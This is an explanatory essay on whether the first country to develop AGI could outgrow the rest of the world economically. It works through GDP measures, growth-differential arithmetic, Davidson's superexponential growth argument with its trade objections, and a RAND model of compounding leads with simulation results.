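# Could the country that leads in AGI outgrow the rest of the world?

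## What it would mean for one country to outgrow the world

A country outgrows the world when it grows faster than everyone else until it produces nearly all of the world's output. Some writers forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all or nearly all the work humans can do, would make this possible for the first country to have it. Its economy would grow so much faster than its rivals' that within decades, or even years, the rest of the world together would produce only a few per cent of global output. The leader would not have to conquer anyone, and the other countries might well be richer than before.

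*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by Tom Davidson for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, treats outgrowing the world as a peaceful route to a "decisive strategic advantage". The philosopher Nick Bostrom used that term in 2014 for a lead in technology and other advantages large enough to allow complete world domination. A country could outgrow the world in output without dominating it, because domination also depends on alliances and nuclear weapons. Even with 95% of world output, it could still face a rival able to destroy its cities.

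The Industrial Revolution is a partial precedent. For centuries most economies had grown at similarly slow rates, but then the industrialising countries pulled away from the rest. Historians call this the Great Divergence, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a paper from the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, raises the possibility that AI will bring a second one. The forecast of one country outgrowing the world goes much further. Several countries industrialised within a few generations of one another, and none came close to 90% of world output.

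### AGI and the kinds of growth

Definitions of AGI differ on whether it includes physical work. The Council of Economic Advisers takes AGI to be a hypothetical AI that can perform all the intellectual tasks humans can, and notes that some people require only many such tasks. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, also defines AGI by cognitive work, done at a competitive cost, but argues that physical work would follow, because a system able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. Forethought counts the automation of physical labour as part of the transition to AGI. The difference matters a lot for output, because an AI that can do only cognitive work still needs people to pour concrete and wire factories, and the supply of workers grows slowly. Once machines do that work too, an economy can expand its workforce by building more machines.

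An economy grows exponentially when its growth rate stays constant. Its doubling time, the time it takes to double its output, is then also constant and equals ln 2 (about 0.69) divided by the growth rate. At 2.3% a year, output doubles every 30 years, roughly the pace Forethought gives for recent history. Two countries that grow exponentially at the same rate keep the same relative size. For example, if American output is eight times British output today, it will still be eight times as large in a century.

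Growth is superexponential when the rate itself rises over time, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. Hyperbolic growth is the form of it in which the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy. If output Y grows at the rate kY, for some constant k, then dY/dt = kY², and the solution is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is output at the start. Each doubling takes half as long as the last. Output goes to infinity as t approaches 1/(kY₀), which no real economy can manage, so the equation can describe at most a stretch of history before some limit binds.

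Under this equation, a larger economy pulls away from a smaller one. Suppose two isolated economies have the same constant in the equation and differ only in their starting size, with one twice as large as the other. The larger grows at first by 2% a year and the smaller by 1%. The larger is three times the size of the smaller after 25 years, six times after 40 years, and about 51 times after 49 years.

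Superexponential growth widens the relative gap between two countries only if each country's growth rate depends on its own size, or on something else it does not share. If their growth rates rise together, for example because both use the same technology, their relative size stays the same. Whether growth rates would depend on such unshared factors after AGI is one of the main points in dispute.

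### Three measures of output

A country's output share is its percentage of world output, usually measured by gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what a country produces in a year. The share depends on how one converts GDPs in different currencies into a common one. One way is to use market exchange rates. The other is to use purchasing power parities, which WIFO's *GDP per capita at purchasing-power parity by economy*, a data note from the Austrian Institute of Economic Research, describes as the relative price of the same basket of goods and services in different countries, with the United States as the base. Prices are lower in China, so a yuan buys more at home than the exchange rate suggests, and China's economy looks larger at purchasing power parity. The same is true of most poorer countries. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* (April 2026) puts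 world output in 2026 at $126.3 trillion at market exchange rates and $222.8 trillion at purchasing power parity.

Economists disagree about whether GDP at purchasing power or at market exchange rates is the better guide to national power. In a talk in September 2026, Paul Krugman compared countries at purchasing power, mainly because exchange rates fluctuate, and concluded that China is now the world's largest economy. Frankel (2026), in *Europe, the US, and China*, accepts purchasing power for comparing living standards but rejects it for comparing power. If China and the United States compete to put a naval base on a small Pacific island, what matters is how much their currencies can buy abroad, and at exchange rates the American economy is still 47% larger. Purchasing-power estimates aren't especially stable either. By Frankel's count, successive international price surveys revised China's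 purchasing-power GDP down by 40%, up by 21%, down by 16% and up by 5%.

Frankel has the stronger argument for trade leverage and sanctions. But neither measure suits an economy that machines are expanding very quickly. The price surveys used to calculate purchasing power parities take place only every three to six years, and an economy that doubled every year would grow between 8-fold and 64-fold between surveys.

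A deeper problem is that GDP weights each good by its price, and automation would make prices collapse. Suppose a country spends half its income on manufactured goods and half on services that people insist on getting from humans. Machines then make a thousand times as many goods at a thousandth of the price, and spending on each half stays the same. Valued at the old prices, output has risen about 500-fold. Valued at the new prices, the same change is only a doubling, because the original goods would be worth almost nothing at those prices. The geometric mean of the two, a standard statistical compromise, gives about 32-fold.

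The same problem affects comparisons between countries. Suppose two such countries start out equal and only one automates. If goods still take half of world spending and services cost the same in both places, the automated country makes 99.9% of the world's goods but has only about 75% of world GDP at current prices. It has clearly outgrown the other in tonnes and kilowatt-hours, but its GDP is only three times as large, a smaller gap than the one between the United States and many of its allies today.

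For this reason Binder measures physical output, the quantity of things an economy can make, and does not try to convert it into GDP. The method uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The entries are in dollars, but they are detailed enough to track the electricity, steel and machinery being bought. Binder argues that military power and material abundance depend on how much gets built rather than on what it sells for. That is a good reason to use the measure for questions about industrial strength. However, physical output leaves out much of what people in rich countries now pay for, and no statistical office publishes a country's share of it.

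### Where the largest economies stand now

On the two GDP measures the current shares are as follows.

| Share of world output | Market exchange rates | Purchasing power |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about 25% | 14.6% |
| China | about 17% | 19.6% |
| European Union | about 18% | about 14% |

The American and Chinese figures at market exchange rates are based on the IMF's October 2026 forecasts for this year: $32.64 trillion for the United States, $21.55 trillion for China and just over $128 trillion for the world. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), a page on a data-visualisation site, collects these forecasts. The two countries' purchasing-power shares are for 2025 and come from the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), which gives the euro area 11.4% but has no line for the whole EU. The EU figures are based on slightly older IMF projections for 2026 in Statistics Times'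 *United States vs EU economy* (2026): $22.5 trillion at market rates and 30.2 trillion international dollars at purchasing power.

The most likely leaders in AGI, the United States and China, would each start with between a seventh and a quarter of world output. Groups of allied countries produce much more.

### The arithmetic of a rising share

How long would it take to get from a quarter to nearly everything? Let s be the leader's share. The ratio of its output to everyone else's is then s/(1−s), which is 1/3 at a share of 25% and 99 at a share of 99%. If the leader grows at one constant rate and the rest of the world at another, this ratio grows at the difference between the two, the growth differential d. Its logarithm therefore rises by d every year, and the time needed to go from a share s₀ to a share s₁ is

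t = [ln(s₁/(1−s₁)) − ln(s₀/(1−s₀))] / d.

Growth here compounds continuously, so an economy that doubles every year has a rate of ln 2, or 0.69, rather than 1. For a leader that starts at 25%, the formula gives these times in years:

| Growth differential | To 50% | To 90% | To 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.01 (one percentage point a year) | 110 | 330 | 569 |
| d = 0.10 (ten points a year) | 11 | 33 | 57 |
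| d = 0.69 (leader doubles yearly, others static) | 1.6 | 4.8 | 8.2 |

The top row covers the kind of growth gap that ordinary economic success produces. With a gap that size, outgrowing the world takes longer than most states have existed. Shares of world GDP move slowly in practice too. The Council of Economic Advisers reports that the EU's share fell from 27% in 1980 to 14% in 2025. By the same formula, that fall required the EU to grow only about 1.8 points a year more slowly than the rest of the world for 45 years, and its output still rose over the period.

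The United States is not currently outgrowing the world. The IMF expects American growth of 2.3% in 2026 and world growth of 3.1% (Kurtenbach 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, Associated Press). Part of that gap comes from weighting countries by purchasing power, which gives fast-growing poorer countries more influence on the average. In April the IMF also forecast world growth of 2.6% using market exchange rates as weights, still slightly above the American rate. The United States would therefore outgrow the world only if current growth rates changed.

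The choice between GDP measures matters a great deal when growth is slow and hardly at all when it is explosive. If the United States starts from its purchasing-power share of 14.6% instead of 25%, each entry rises by 67 years in the top row, about seven in the middle row and about one in the bottom row.

The leader can outgrow the rest of the world even if other countries also grow quickly. Suppose the leader doubles its output every year and everyone else doubles theirs every two years, a pace no large economy has ever approached. The leader's share of world output rises from 25% to 90% in nine and a half years. In that time, the rest of the world's output grows 27-fold, but its share falls from 75% to 10%.

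The formula assumes a constant differential, but in real economies the differential will vary. The same reasoning still applies, because the change in the leader's share depends on the sum of the yearly differentials. Going from 25% to 90% takes a total of 3.3, whether that comes from 0.10 a year for 33 years or 0.69 a year for just under five. The sum will reach 3.3 sooner if the differential rises with the leader's size, and may never reach it if the differential fades as others catch up.

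The thresholds for outgrowing the world are conventions. Writers use half of world output, 90%, 99%, or, in work from the research organisation RAND, a hundredfold gap between leader and follower. Nothing in economics changes when a country passes 90%, and if the gap in growth rates stays constant, going from 90% to 99% takes longer than going from 50% to 90%. Half is arguably a more meaningful threshold, but only in models where growth depends on size, because a country above it is larger than all possible rivals combined. A hundredfold gap equals a 99% share only if the follower is the entire rest of the world. A leader a hundred times the size of one rival could still hold just half of world output if other countries held most of the rest.

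There are four views of the growth differential. The first is that the largest automated economy would grow fastest because it is the largest, so its lead would keep widening until it produced nearly everything. Davidson, who sets out this argument in the Forethought essay, tentatively concludes that the leader in AI probably could outgrow the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. Analysts at RAND think a lead compounds in this way only under certain conditions. Others expect trade, copying and theft to spread the gains from AI to rivals and trading partners, which would pull the differential back towards zero. Finally, many economists doubt that AI will add much to growth anywhere. If the leader grew one percentage point a year faster than the rest of the world until 2050, its share of world output would rise from 25% to about 30%.

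## The view that the largest automated economy would outgrow all others

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, gave an early account of one automated economy outgrowing its rivals in a June 2024 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. Today, he says, a new factory is worth less if there are no extra workers to staff it. Once machines can do all the work, factories, robots and power plants can build more of themselves, doubling at a regular interval that he thinks could be months. A small AI lead by one alliance over another could then become a huge lead in economic capability. In his example, a country's robotic industry doubles 12 times in a year, growing to 4,096 times its original size, while a rival one year behind is only starting this growth.

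The gap in Shulman's example comes entirely from the head start. The doubling time is constant, so the 4,096-fold gap stops widening once a rival automates and grows at the same speed, and the rival catches up after the leader runs out of room to grow. Shulman therefore adds that the leader could use its one-year lead to claim unowned resources at sea and in space. A country's initial size hardly matters in his account. He imagines the United Arab Emirates multiplying its income a hundredfold by allowing construction that the United States holds back. He thinks explosive growth will more likely than not happen, or at least clearly begin, within 20 years of the interview, but that estimate doesn't cover whether one country would outgrow the rest. He also makes a separate military argument that the leader's drones and interceptors could break nuclear deterrence.

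Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar forecast the same year in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. The chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* is mainly about how a lead of a year or two in superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could decide a war. In one short passage, he finds it plausible that growth could reach tens of per cent a year, and expects the leaders' GDP to "trounce" that of those behind within a decade at most. The arithmetic roughly supports him. If a leader with 25% of world output grew 30% a year while everyone else grew 3%, it would have 77% after ten years. But this requires everyone else to stay slow for the whole decade, and he warns in the same chapter that China could steal the key algorithms, or the trained AI itself, and match American capabilities.

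Another chapter of Situational Awareness, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, goes further, suggesting growth of 30% a year or more, and quite possibly several doublings a year. Aschenbrenner compares this to the jump in growth that came with the Industrial Revolution. He expects regulation and public resistance to hold down overall GDP, but expects faster growth where governments remove these barriers, for example in military production. Neither chapter's argument depends on the leader being large.

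Davidson's August 2025 Forethought essay adds a reason why the gap might keep widening even after the follower has automated too. He calls it the Superexponential Growth Argument, and in its simplest form, the larger of two countries pulls away even if both automate on the same day.

### How output would buy more labour

In an ordinary economy, people can turn part of their output into machines but not into workers, which limits how much growth investment can produce. In a textbook model where a third of income goes to the owners of machines, doubling the machines while the workforce stays the same raises output by only about 26%. The next doubling adds another 26% but takes twice as many new machines. Aschenbrenner gives the same explanation for why factories that build factories haven't already covered the planet.

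AGI that also automated physical work would remove this limit. A country could spend its output on chips and robots, which would serve as new workers. They would produce more output, which the country could spend on more chips and robots. Doubling the machines would also double the workforce, so output would double.

This loop alone gives exponential growth, however fast. An economy with twice as many robots builds twice as many new ones each year, so it takes as long to double as before. For the growth rate to rise, technology has to improve along with output. A larger economy can run more automated researchers, which find better designs for robots, chips and factories. Each machine then produces more, so the economy doubles in less time. Davidson claims that the new loop from output to labour, combined with the feedback loops economies already have, would make the growth rate rise.

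Davidson had already used the same idea to explain past growth in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). The paper points out that for most of the last 10,000 years, labour, capital and technology all increased as output rose. More food supported more people, who built more tools and had more ideas, and growth sped up. Then families in richer countries began to have fewer children, so more output no longer meant more workers, and growth in income per person in the leading economies has been roughly constant for 150 years. AGI would restore the link between output and labour, because more output could be used to build more machines that do the work of people.

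To argue that one country could outgrow the rest, Davidson first assumes that countries neither trade nor learn from one another. Each country's technology then depends on its own research, which depends on its own output, so the bigger economy improves its technology sooner and grows faster. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much, and the argument fails if they are right.

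### Two countries on the same equation

Davidson illustrates the argument using the hyperbolic equation given earlier, Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), with the same k for every country. Suppose the leader starts with an output of 2 and the follower with 1, and the leader initially grows 3% a year. A country's growth rate at any moment is kY, so k is 0.015 and the follower initially grows 1.5% a year.

| Year | Leader's output | Leader's growth rate | Follower's output | Follower's growth rate | Ratio |
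|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3% | 1 | 1.5% | 2 |
| 20 | 5 | 7.5% | 1.43 | 2.1% | 3.5 |
| 30 | 20 | 30% | 1.82 | 2.7% | 11 |
| 33 | 200 | 300% | 1.98 | 3.0% | 101 |

For the first 20 years, the leader's growth looks strong but not unprecedented. Most of the gap between the leader and the follower opens in the last three years, when the leader's output rises tenfold. By year 33 the leader is growing by about 300% a year, doubling every 12 weeks, and four months later the equation gives it infinite output. The follower's output nearly doubles over the 33 years, and its growth also speeds up.

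The reason for the pattern is easiest to see from the reciprocals of output. Turning the equation upside down gives

1/Y(t) = 1/Y₀ − kt.

The reciprocal falls by the same amount, k, every year in both countries, so the difference between the two reciprocals never changes. In this example it is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. If L is the leader's output and F the follower's, then 1/F − 1/L = 1/2 at every date. Multiplying through by L gives

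L/F − 1 = L/2.

L must therefore reach 198, which is 99 times its starting output, for the leader to be 100 times as large as the follower. More generally, if the leader starts R₀ times as large as the follower and multiplies its own output by G, it becomes 1 + (R₀ − 1)G times as large as the follower.

The leader can open up a huge gap only by growing to many times its initial size, and the smaller its initial lead, the more it has to grow. The American economy is about 1.5 times the size of China's at market exchange rates, so it would have to grow more than 190-fold to become 100 times the size of China's. The argument therefore holds only if output can grow a hundredfold or more before energy, land or materials run short.

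Davidson also has a version of the argument that doesn't rely on this equation. If two countries follow the same accelerating path, one behind the other, the leader's advantage in years stays fixed while its advantage in output grows. In an example from a footnote to the Forethought essay, the leader is 50% larger when growth is 3% a year, which puts it about 14 years ahead. Once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, so the leader is 128 times as large as the follower and has more than 99% of their combined output. The fast doubling has to last the full 14 years, though, because the ratio between the two countries' outputs at any date is the factor by which the leader has grown over the previous 14 years.

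In Forethought's January 2026 podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill suggest that having twice a rival's GDP could mean a technological lead of 30 years. That fits GDP's recent doubling time of about 30 years. A 30-year lead in technology is much more impressive than a twofold lead in GDP, but GDP is a guide to it only if the two countries are on the same growth path. Britain's GDP is far smaller than America's today, but British technology is nowhere near a century behind, because the two countries trade and share knowledge.

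The version in years is safer to rely on, since growth can accelerate without following a hyperbola. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which studies AI improving AI, finds that growth towards infinite output in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent models suggest. It also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite in a finite time. A leader growing in this way would also pull away if its growth depended on its own size.

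But if growth accelerates more gently, the leader has to grow more to gain the same relative lead. Suppose growth rates rise with the square root of output, so that doubling an economy raises its growth rate by 41% instead of 100%. A leader that starts at twice the follower's size would then have to grow about 470-fold, rather than 99-fold, to become a hundred times as large as the follower.

The equation also gives both countries the same k, so an economy of a given size grows equally fast in either country. That might not be true of the United States and China. A country whose government approves power stations quickly, or forces households to save more, could have a higher k. In the example above, the follower would grow faster than the leader from the start if its k were more than twice the leader's. Davidson and MacAskill consider in their podcast the related possibility that authoritarian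 states could lose the race to AGI and still win the race to industrial dominance. The claim that the largest economy grows fastest therefore applies to economies that are equally good at turning output into further growth.

### Why the leader would need more than half

Davidson's first objection to his own argument is that countries trade. If the United States and Britain trade extensively, each country's growth draws on the other's output. Growth then depends on the size of the whole trading bloc, with larger blocs growing faster.

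Suppose the world divides into two blocs that trade freely within themselves but not with each other. Their outputs are A and B, and each bloc's growth rate is proportional to its output, so the rates are kA and kB. Bloc A gains on bloc B only if A is larger than B. The leading bloc therefore has to produce more than half of world output to outgrow the other.

The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If no countries traded, that would be enough to outgrow every other country, because every other economy is smaller. But if the rest of the world traded as one bloc, it would be three times as large as the United States and would grow three times as fast. Under the hyperbolic equation, American output would have risen by only half by the time the bloc's output went to infinity. Davidson's version of this example assumes that everyone gets AGI at the same time, so the United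 States has no head start to make up for its smaller size.

Davidson doubts that the United States could bargain its way past half of world output by trading with members of the larger bloc on terms that favour itself. A country's bargaining power depends on what happens to it if the talks fail, and if these talks failed, the United States' share of world output would shrink towards zero. He thinks a natural deal would split the gains from trade so that everyone's share stayed the same, and he notes that a century of trade hasn't given the United States a majority of world output. A country that already had more than half could refuse to trade and still outgrow the others, so it could insist on terms that left it able to do so.

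A bloc that produces just over half of world output is still far from producing nearly all of it. The table applies the two-country formula to two blocs that don't trade with each other, and shows the factor by which the larger bloc would have to multiply its output to get there.

| Starting share | Growth needed to reach 90% | Growth needed to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 196-fold | 2,401-fold |
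| 60% | 16-fold | 196-fold |
| 75% | 4-fold | 49-fold |

A bloc with 51% would have to double more than eleven times to reach 99%, and its rival would be growing nearly as fast for most of that time. Starting from 75%, the bloc would need fewer than six doublings. The size of a leader's majority when accelerating growth begins could therefore determine whether it outgrows the world before it reaches the limits to growth.

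The more-than-half condition assumes that the rest of the world acts as a single bloc. If a leader with 40% of world output faced two blocs of 30% each that refused to trade with each other, it would outgrow both because it was larger than either. It would reach 90% of world output after growing 51-fold. The leader therefore only has to be larger than the largest bloc against it, and having more than half of world output guarantees this. The other countries would have a strong reason to unite, but they would have to do so before the leader passed half of world output.

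Davidson thinks a lead in AI could plausibly raise the United States or China above half of world output, partly because Britain's share rose so much as it industrialised. Alternatively, the United States and its allies could form a majority bloc, but the members of a bloc that trade freely all grow at about the same rate, so their relative sizes don't change. If a bloc with slightly more than half of world output outgrew everyone else, and the United States made up half of that bloc, the United States would end up with about half of world output, and no single country would have outgrown the rest of the world.

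An actor that starts far below half would need a period in which nobody else could automate. Davidson considers the extreme case of a single company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI. He estimates that the world's physical capital, such as factories, machines and buildings, is worth about $400 trillion. If the company acquired $1 trillion of it and then had nine months before rivals caught up, its capital would have to double every month to overtake the rest, reaching $512 trillion. He estimates a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI, and thinks the company would probably fail. In a later note, he says its success is more plausible than he first thought, because its AI might by then have improved far beyond the first AGI.

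### The cost of going it alone

The equations above treat output as a single quantity, but growth requires many different products, and no country makes all the essential ones. Davidson gives the example of semiconductors. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could expand its production of those chips. The same is true of many other steps in the supply chain, most of which take place in other countries.

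Davidson replies by comparing two ways the leader could stop trading with other countries. He supposes that a sudden decoupling might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level, which would be far worse than any modern recession. But if everyone's output falls by the same proportion, shares don't change. A leader with 60% of world output still has 60% and can go on to outgrow the others. He adds that the loss might not last long. If GDP were doubling every year, or eventually every week, a country might accept a short period of slower growth in return for lasting economic dominance.

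His reply works much better late in the process than early on. Under the hyperbolic equation, a threefold fall in output also cuts the growth rate to a third. An economy that had been growing at the rate g then needs 2/g years to return to its old size. At 3% growth this takes 67 years, which no government would accept. An economy that had been doubling every year recovers in just under three years, and one that had been doubling every week recovers in about three weeks. So the leader has a strong reason to keep trading until growth is already very fast. But waiting also helps its trading partners, who go on learning from its products and building up their own automated industries.

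The assumption that everyone loses equally also matters a lot. Suppose the leader starts with 60% of world output, and its output falls by two-thirds while everyone else's falls by half. The two sides would then be the same size. The losses could easily be uneven in either direction. The rest of the world would keep ASML and the Taiwanese chip factories, and its countries could keep trading with one another, but it would lose access to the leader's AI, which might be worth more than all of these.

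The other way is to decouple gradually, which Davidson finds especially plausible. The leader reduces trade step by step as it learns to make what it used to import. Its output never falls, but it grows more slowly than it would with full trade, and growth in the rest of the world slows too. This avoids the sudden collapse but gives other countries time to respond. For example, they could withhold lithography machines or minerals while the leader still needs them, or use the years of warning to build a larger bloc of their own.

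Davidson suggests that the two sides might prefer a deal. A leader with a clear majority could threaten to stop trading, then agree to continue on terms that spared everyone the loss but still let it outgrow the others. In theory the others should accept, since refusing would leave them poorer and they would fall behind anyway. But they would have to be sure of falling behind, and a government that thought it could survive a few bad years and then catch up would have good reason to refuse.

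I think this is too quick to count the objection as answered, but it does shift the argument.

### Davidson's tentative conclusion

Davidson isn't persuaded that dependence on trade would stop a determined leader. He finds fairly convincing the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology, which would invalidate the assumption that each country's growth depends on its own research.

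By the end of the essay, he argues that to outgrow the world, a country or bloc must have more than half of world output, accept lower output in the short term, act as a coordinated whole and work hard to keep its technology from spreading. Members of a bloc must also trust that a majority among them won't later outgrow the rest in the same way, which he thinks a shared ideology could ensure. He thinks the most likely route is a coalition of the United States and its allies that extends today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. Another route is a small group that seizes power in the United States and uses obedient AI to run the government and the economy, including its trade.

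Davidson describes the essay as speculative and is tentative about its conclusions. He calls the Superexponential Growth Argument "pretty strong", especially for a trading bloc, but doesn't know whether it withstands the objection about copying. He doesn't estimate the probability that the United States, or a bloc led by it, would pass 90% of world output, and says he is "pretty unsure" whether the spread of technology would prevent it.

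## The view that a lead compounds only under certain conditions

Davidson left open whether the spread of technology would stop a leader from outgrowing everyone else. Sytsma's RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) models the forces that widen a lead and those that erode it. In this model, a lead in AGI fades, as most technological leads have, if rivals copy the leader's technology and build up their own industry quickly enough, but even a small lead becomes enormous if the leader turns its advantage into further advantages faster than rivals can copy them.

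Sytsma says a leader has a "decisive economic advantage" when the economy's own feedback keeps widening its lead and, barring a large outside shock, no policy available to the follower could restore the balance in time to matter. The term adapts Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" but covers only productivity and income. Sytsma takes no position on whether a country with such an advantage could coerce others.

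### Three gaps between the leader and the follower

The model has two economies, each a country or a bloc, and tracks three gaps between them. The technology gap, Δx, measures how much more productive the leader's technology makes each unit of labour, whether human or AI. The deployment gap, Δz, measures how much more labour the leader has at work per person, counting AI systems as workers. The hardware gap, Δh, is the difference in the chips, data centres and electricity that run those systems.

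Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio. A gap of 0 means that the two economies are level, 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means that it has a hundred times as much. After the leader's initial head start is over, the gaps change as follows:

dΔx/dt = λxΔx + β × min(Δz, Δh)

dΔz/dt = ρΔx + λzΔz − τ × max(Δz − Δh, 0)

dΔh/dt = μΔy + λhΔh

The three λs describe how each gap would change by itself. A negative λ means the gap closes as the follower copies the leader's work or builds its own. For example, a λx of −0.14 halves the technology gap about every five years. β is the rate at which the leader improves its technology by using AI widely. The minimum appears next to β because a country learns only from systems it has the hardware to run. ρ is the rate at which better technology leads to wider use, τ reduces deployment when it exceeds what the hardware can support,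 and μ is the rate at which higher income pays for more hardware. During the head start, each equation also has a constant that adds to the gap regardless of the other terms.

Δy is the gap in income per person, which depends on technology, labour and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. If investment responds quickly and capital costs the same in both economies, then Δy = Δx + Δz. A leader with technology twice as good and three times as much labour per person then has six times the income per person. If capital builds up slowly, the same advantages at first give it only about 3.5 times the income, because capital accounts for 30% of income in the model and hasn't yet adjusted. When hardware is scarce, Δh replaces Δz in both cases, since AI systems without chips produce nothing.

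### How a lead grows without an intelligence explosion

A lead compounds most simply when λx is positive. The leader then uses its better AI to improve AI faster than the follower can, and the technology gap grows on its own. Sytsma treats this as an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid AI progress caused by AI improving AI. But a lead can also compound when λx is negative and the technology gap would otherwise close.

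One way is the development flywheel, in which using AI improves it and better AI gets used more. Suppose hardware is plentiful and the technology gap is 1. That gap adds ρ a year to the deployment gap, which also shrinks at the rate |λz|, so it can sustain a deployment gap of ρ/|λz|. Learning from that extra deployment adds βρ/|λz| a year to the technology gap, while copying takes away |λx|. The lead grows if the gain is larger than the loss, which gives the condition

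βρ > λxλz.

Both λs are negative here, so their product is positive.

When hardware is scarce, the leader can't deploy more AI just because its AI is better. It has to buy more hardware first. Higher income pays for chips and power stations, these let it run more AI, it learns from running them, and its income rises again. With fast-adjusting capital, this loop widens the lead if

βμ > λx(λh + μ).

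The right side includes μ because hardware raises income, which pays for more hardware, so a hardware gap fades more slowly than λh alone implies.

Sytsma works through several illustrative cases that all begin with a six-month head start. By the end of the head start, the leader's income per person is roughly 65% higher. The table shows three cases in which λx is negative. In each, the first number is the strength of the loop and the second is the strength of the opposing forces. The last column, which follows from the equations, gives the long-run path of the logarithmic gap.

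| Case | Ample hardware | Scarce hardware | Path of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 against 0.0625 | 0.0005 against 0.06 | halves about every 3 years |
| Stable gap | 0.08 against 0.0225 | 0.01 against 0.015 | halves about every 32 years |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 against 0.04 | 0.09 against 0.02 | doubles about every 4.5 years |

The flywheel case passes both tests easily. With unlimited hardware, the gap would double every year, but deployment soon requires more chips than are available. How fast the gap grows then depends on how quickly the leader can pay for more.

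The stable-gap case is closer to the threshold between a shrinking lead and a growing one. The gap closes very slowly, and only because hardware is scarce. With ample hardware, the lead would compound. It would also grow if reinvestment rose modestly, with μ going from 0.05 to 0.065, because the loop would then be stronger than the forces against it. Scarce chips can therefore help the follower in one economy and the leader in another, depending on how much of its extra income the leader puts into hardware.

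### Four thousand simulated contests

Nobody knows the real values of these parameters, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years each time. There were 500 runs for each combination of head start (3, 6, 12 or 24 months) and capital (fast or slow).

| Parameter | Range | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|
| λx (technology gap) | −0.30 to 0.50 | how fast research becomes obsolete; a scenario of AI improving AI |
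| λz (deployment gap) | −0.36 to −0.09 | the spread of smartphones |
| λh (hardware gap) | −0.37 to −0.10 | building times for chip factories and data centres |
| μ (income to hardware) | 0.003 to 0.10 | today's cloud spending up to wartime mobilisation |
| β and ρ (learning and wider use) | 0 to 1 | no precedent |
| τ (pull of scarce hardware) | 0.1 to 0.9 | no precedent |

The ranges for β and ρ are generous. If β were 1, a leader with 2.7 times the follower's labour per person would also improve its technology 2.7-fold a year relative to the follower's. With such wide ranges, about 86% of runs with a negative λx met the flywheel condition. But only two of the 4,000 runs reached a hundredfold income gap through the flywheel alone, because hardware nearly always ran short first.

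In every combination of head start and capital, 20% to 24% of the runs converged, meaning the lead would eventually fade. The share that reached a hundredfold gap in income per person within 20 years varied more.

| Head start | Fast capital | Slow capital |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

The remaining runs, between 16% and 38% depending on the combination, count as diverging but had not reached a hundredfold gap by year 20. On average, the leader in these runs was only about 30% richer per person than the follower. A lead can therefore count as compounding in the model and still be modest after two decades.

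A longer head start made the hundredfold gap more common but hardly changed the share of runs that converged. In this model, a head start makes a compounding lead larger by a given date but doesn't turn a fading lead into a compounding one. In Shulman's example, by contrast, the head start produced the entire gap.

The hundredfold threshold is a benchmark for extreme dominance and isn't part of the definition of a decisive economic advantage. If the leader and follower had the same population and the leader spent 10% of its income on hardware, then at a hundredfold gap its hardware budget for one year would equal everything the follower produces in ten years. Sytsma finds similar patterns with other thresholds.

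To go from parity to a hundredfold gap in 20 years, the leader's income per person has to grow about 26% a year relative to the follower's, because 1.26 to the 20th power is about 100. If the follower's income stood still, the growth differential would be 26 percentage points. If the follower grew 3% a year, the leader would have to grow about 30% a year, a rate often used to define explosive growth. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) gives a differential of similar size, though between two ways of developing AI rather than between two rivals.

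Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λx. They took about ten years on average. Another 80 reached that gap through hardware reinvestment and two through the flywheel. Sytsma's shorter essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time of about 14.5 years without self-reinforcing technology and about three years for the fastest runs with it.

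These shares depend on how often the random draws assume that technology reinforces itself, so they aren't probabilities, and Sytsma doesn't present them as forecasts. λx is equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.30 and 0.50, so it is positive in about five-eighths of the runs. By that count, roughly 78% of the runs with self-reinforcing technology reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the runs without it.

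The overall result therefore depends heavily on one's view of λx. Someone who accepts every other range and thinks there is a 10% chance that a technology lead would reinforce itself should expect a hundredfold gap in about 13% of cases. At a 50% chance, the figure is about 42%. The simulations show that a lead could compound without an intelligence explosion, but they give little reason to expect a hundredfold gap within 20 years unless one occurs.

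### What the follower could do

Sytsma also tests whether a follower could stop the leader after falling well behind. The test reruns each contest that ended in a hundredfold gap from the moment the leader's income per person reached five times the follower's. The follower then adopts one of two policies and keeps it until year 20.

Full-stack denial combines controls on advanced chips with restrictions on supply chains and infrastructure. In the model, it slows the leader's technological progress, weakens learning from deployment and makes it harder to add hardware. Ecosystem containment is meant to keep other countries from adopting the leader's AI, for example through technical standards, procurement rules and limits on access to platforms. It mainly weakens the feedback loop between better technology and wider use.

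| Policy | Gaps averted with self-reinforcing technology | Gaps averted without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
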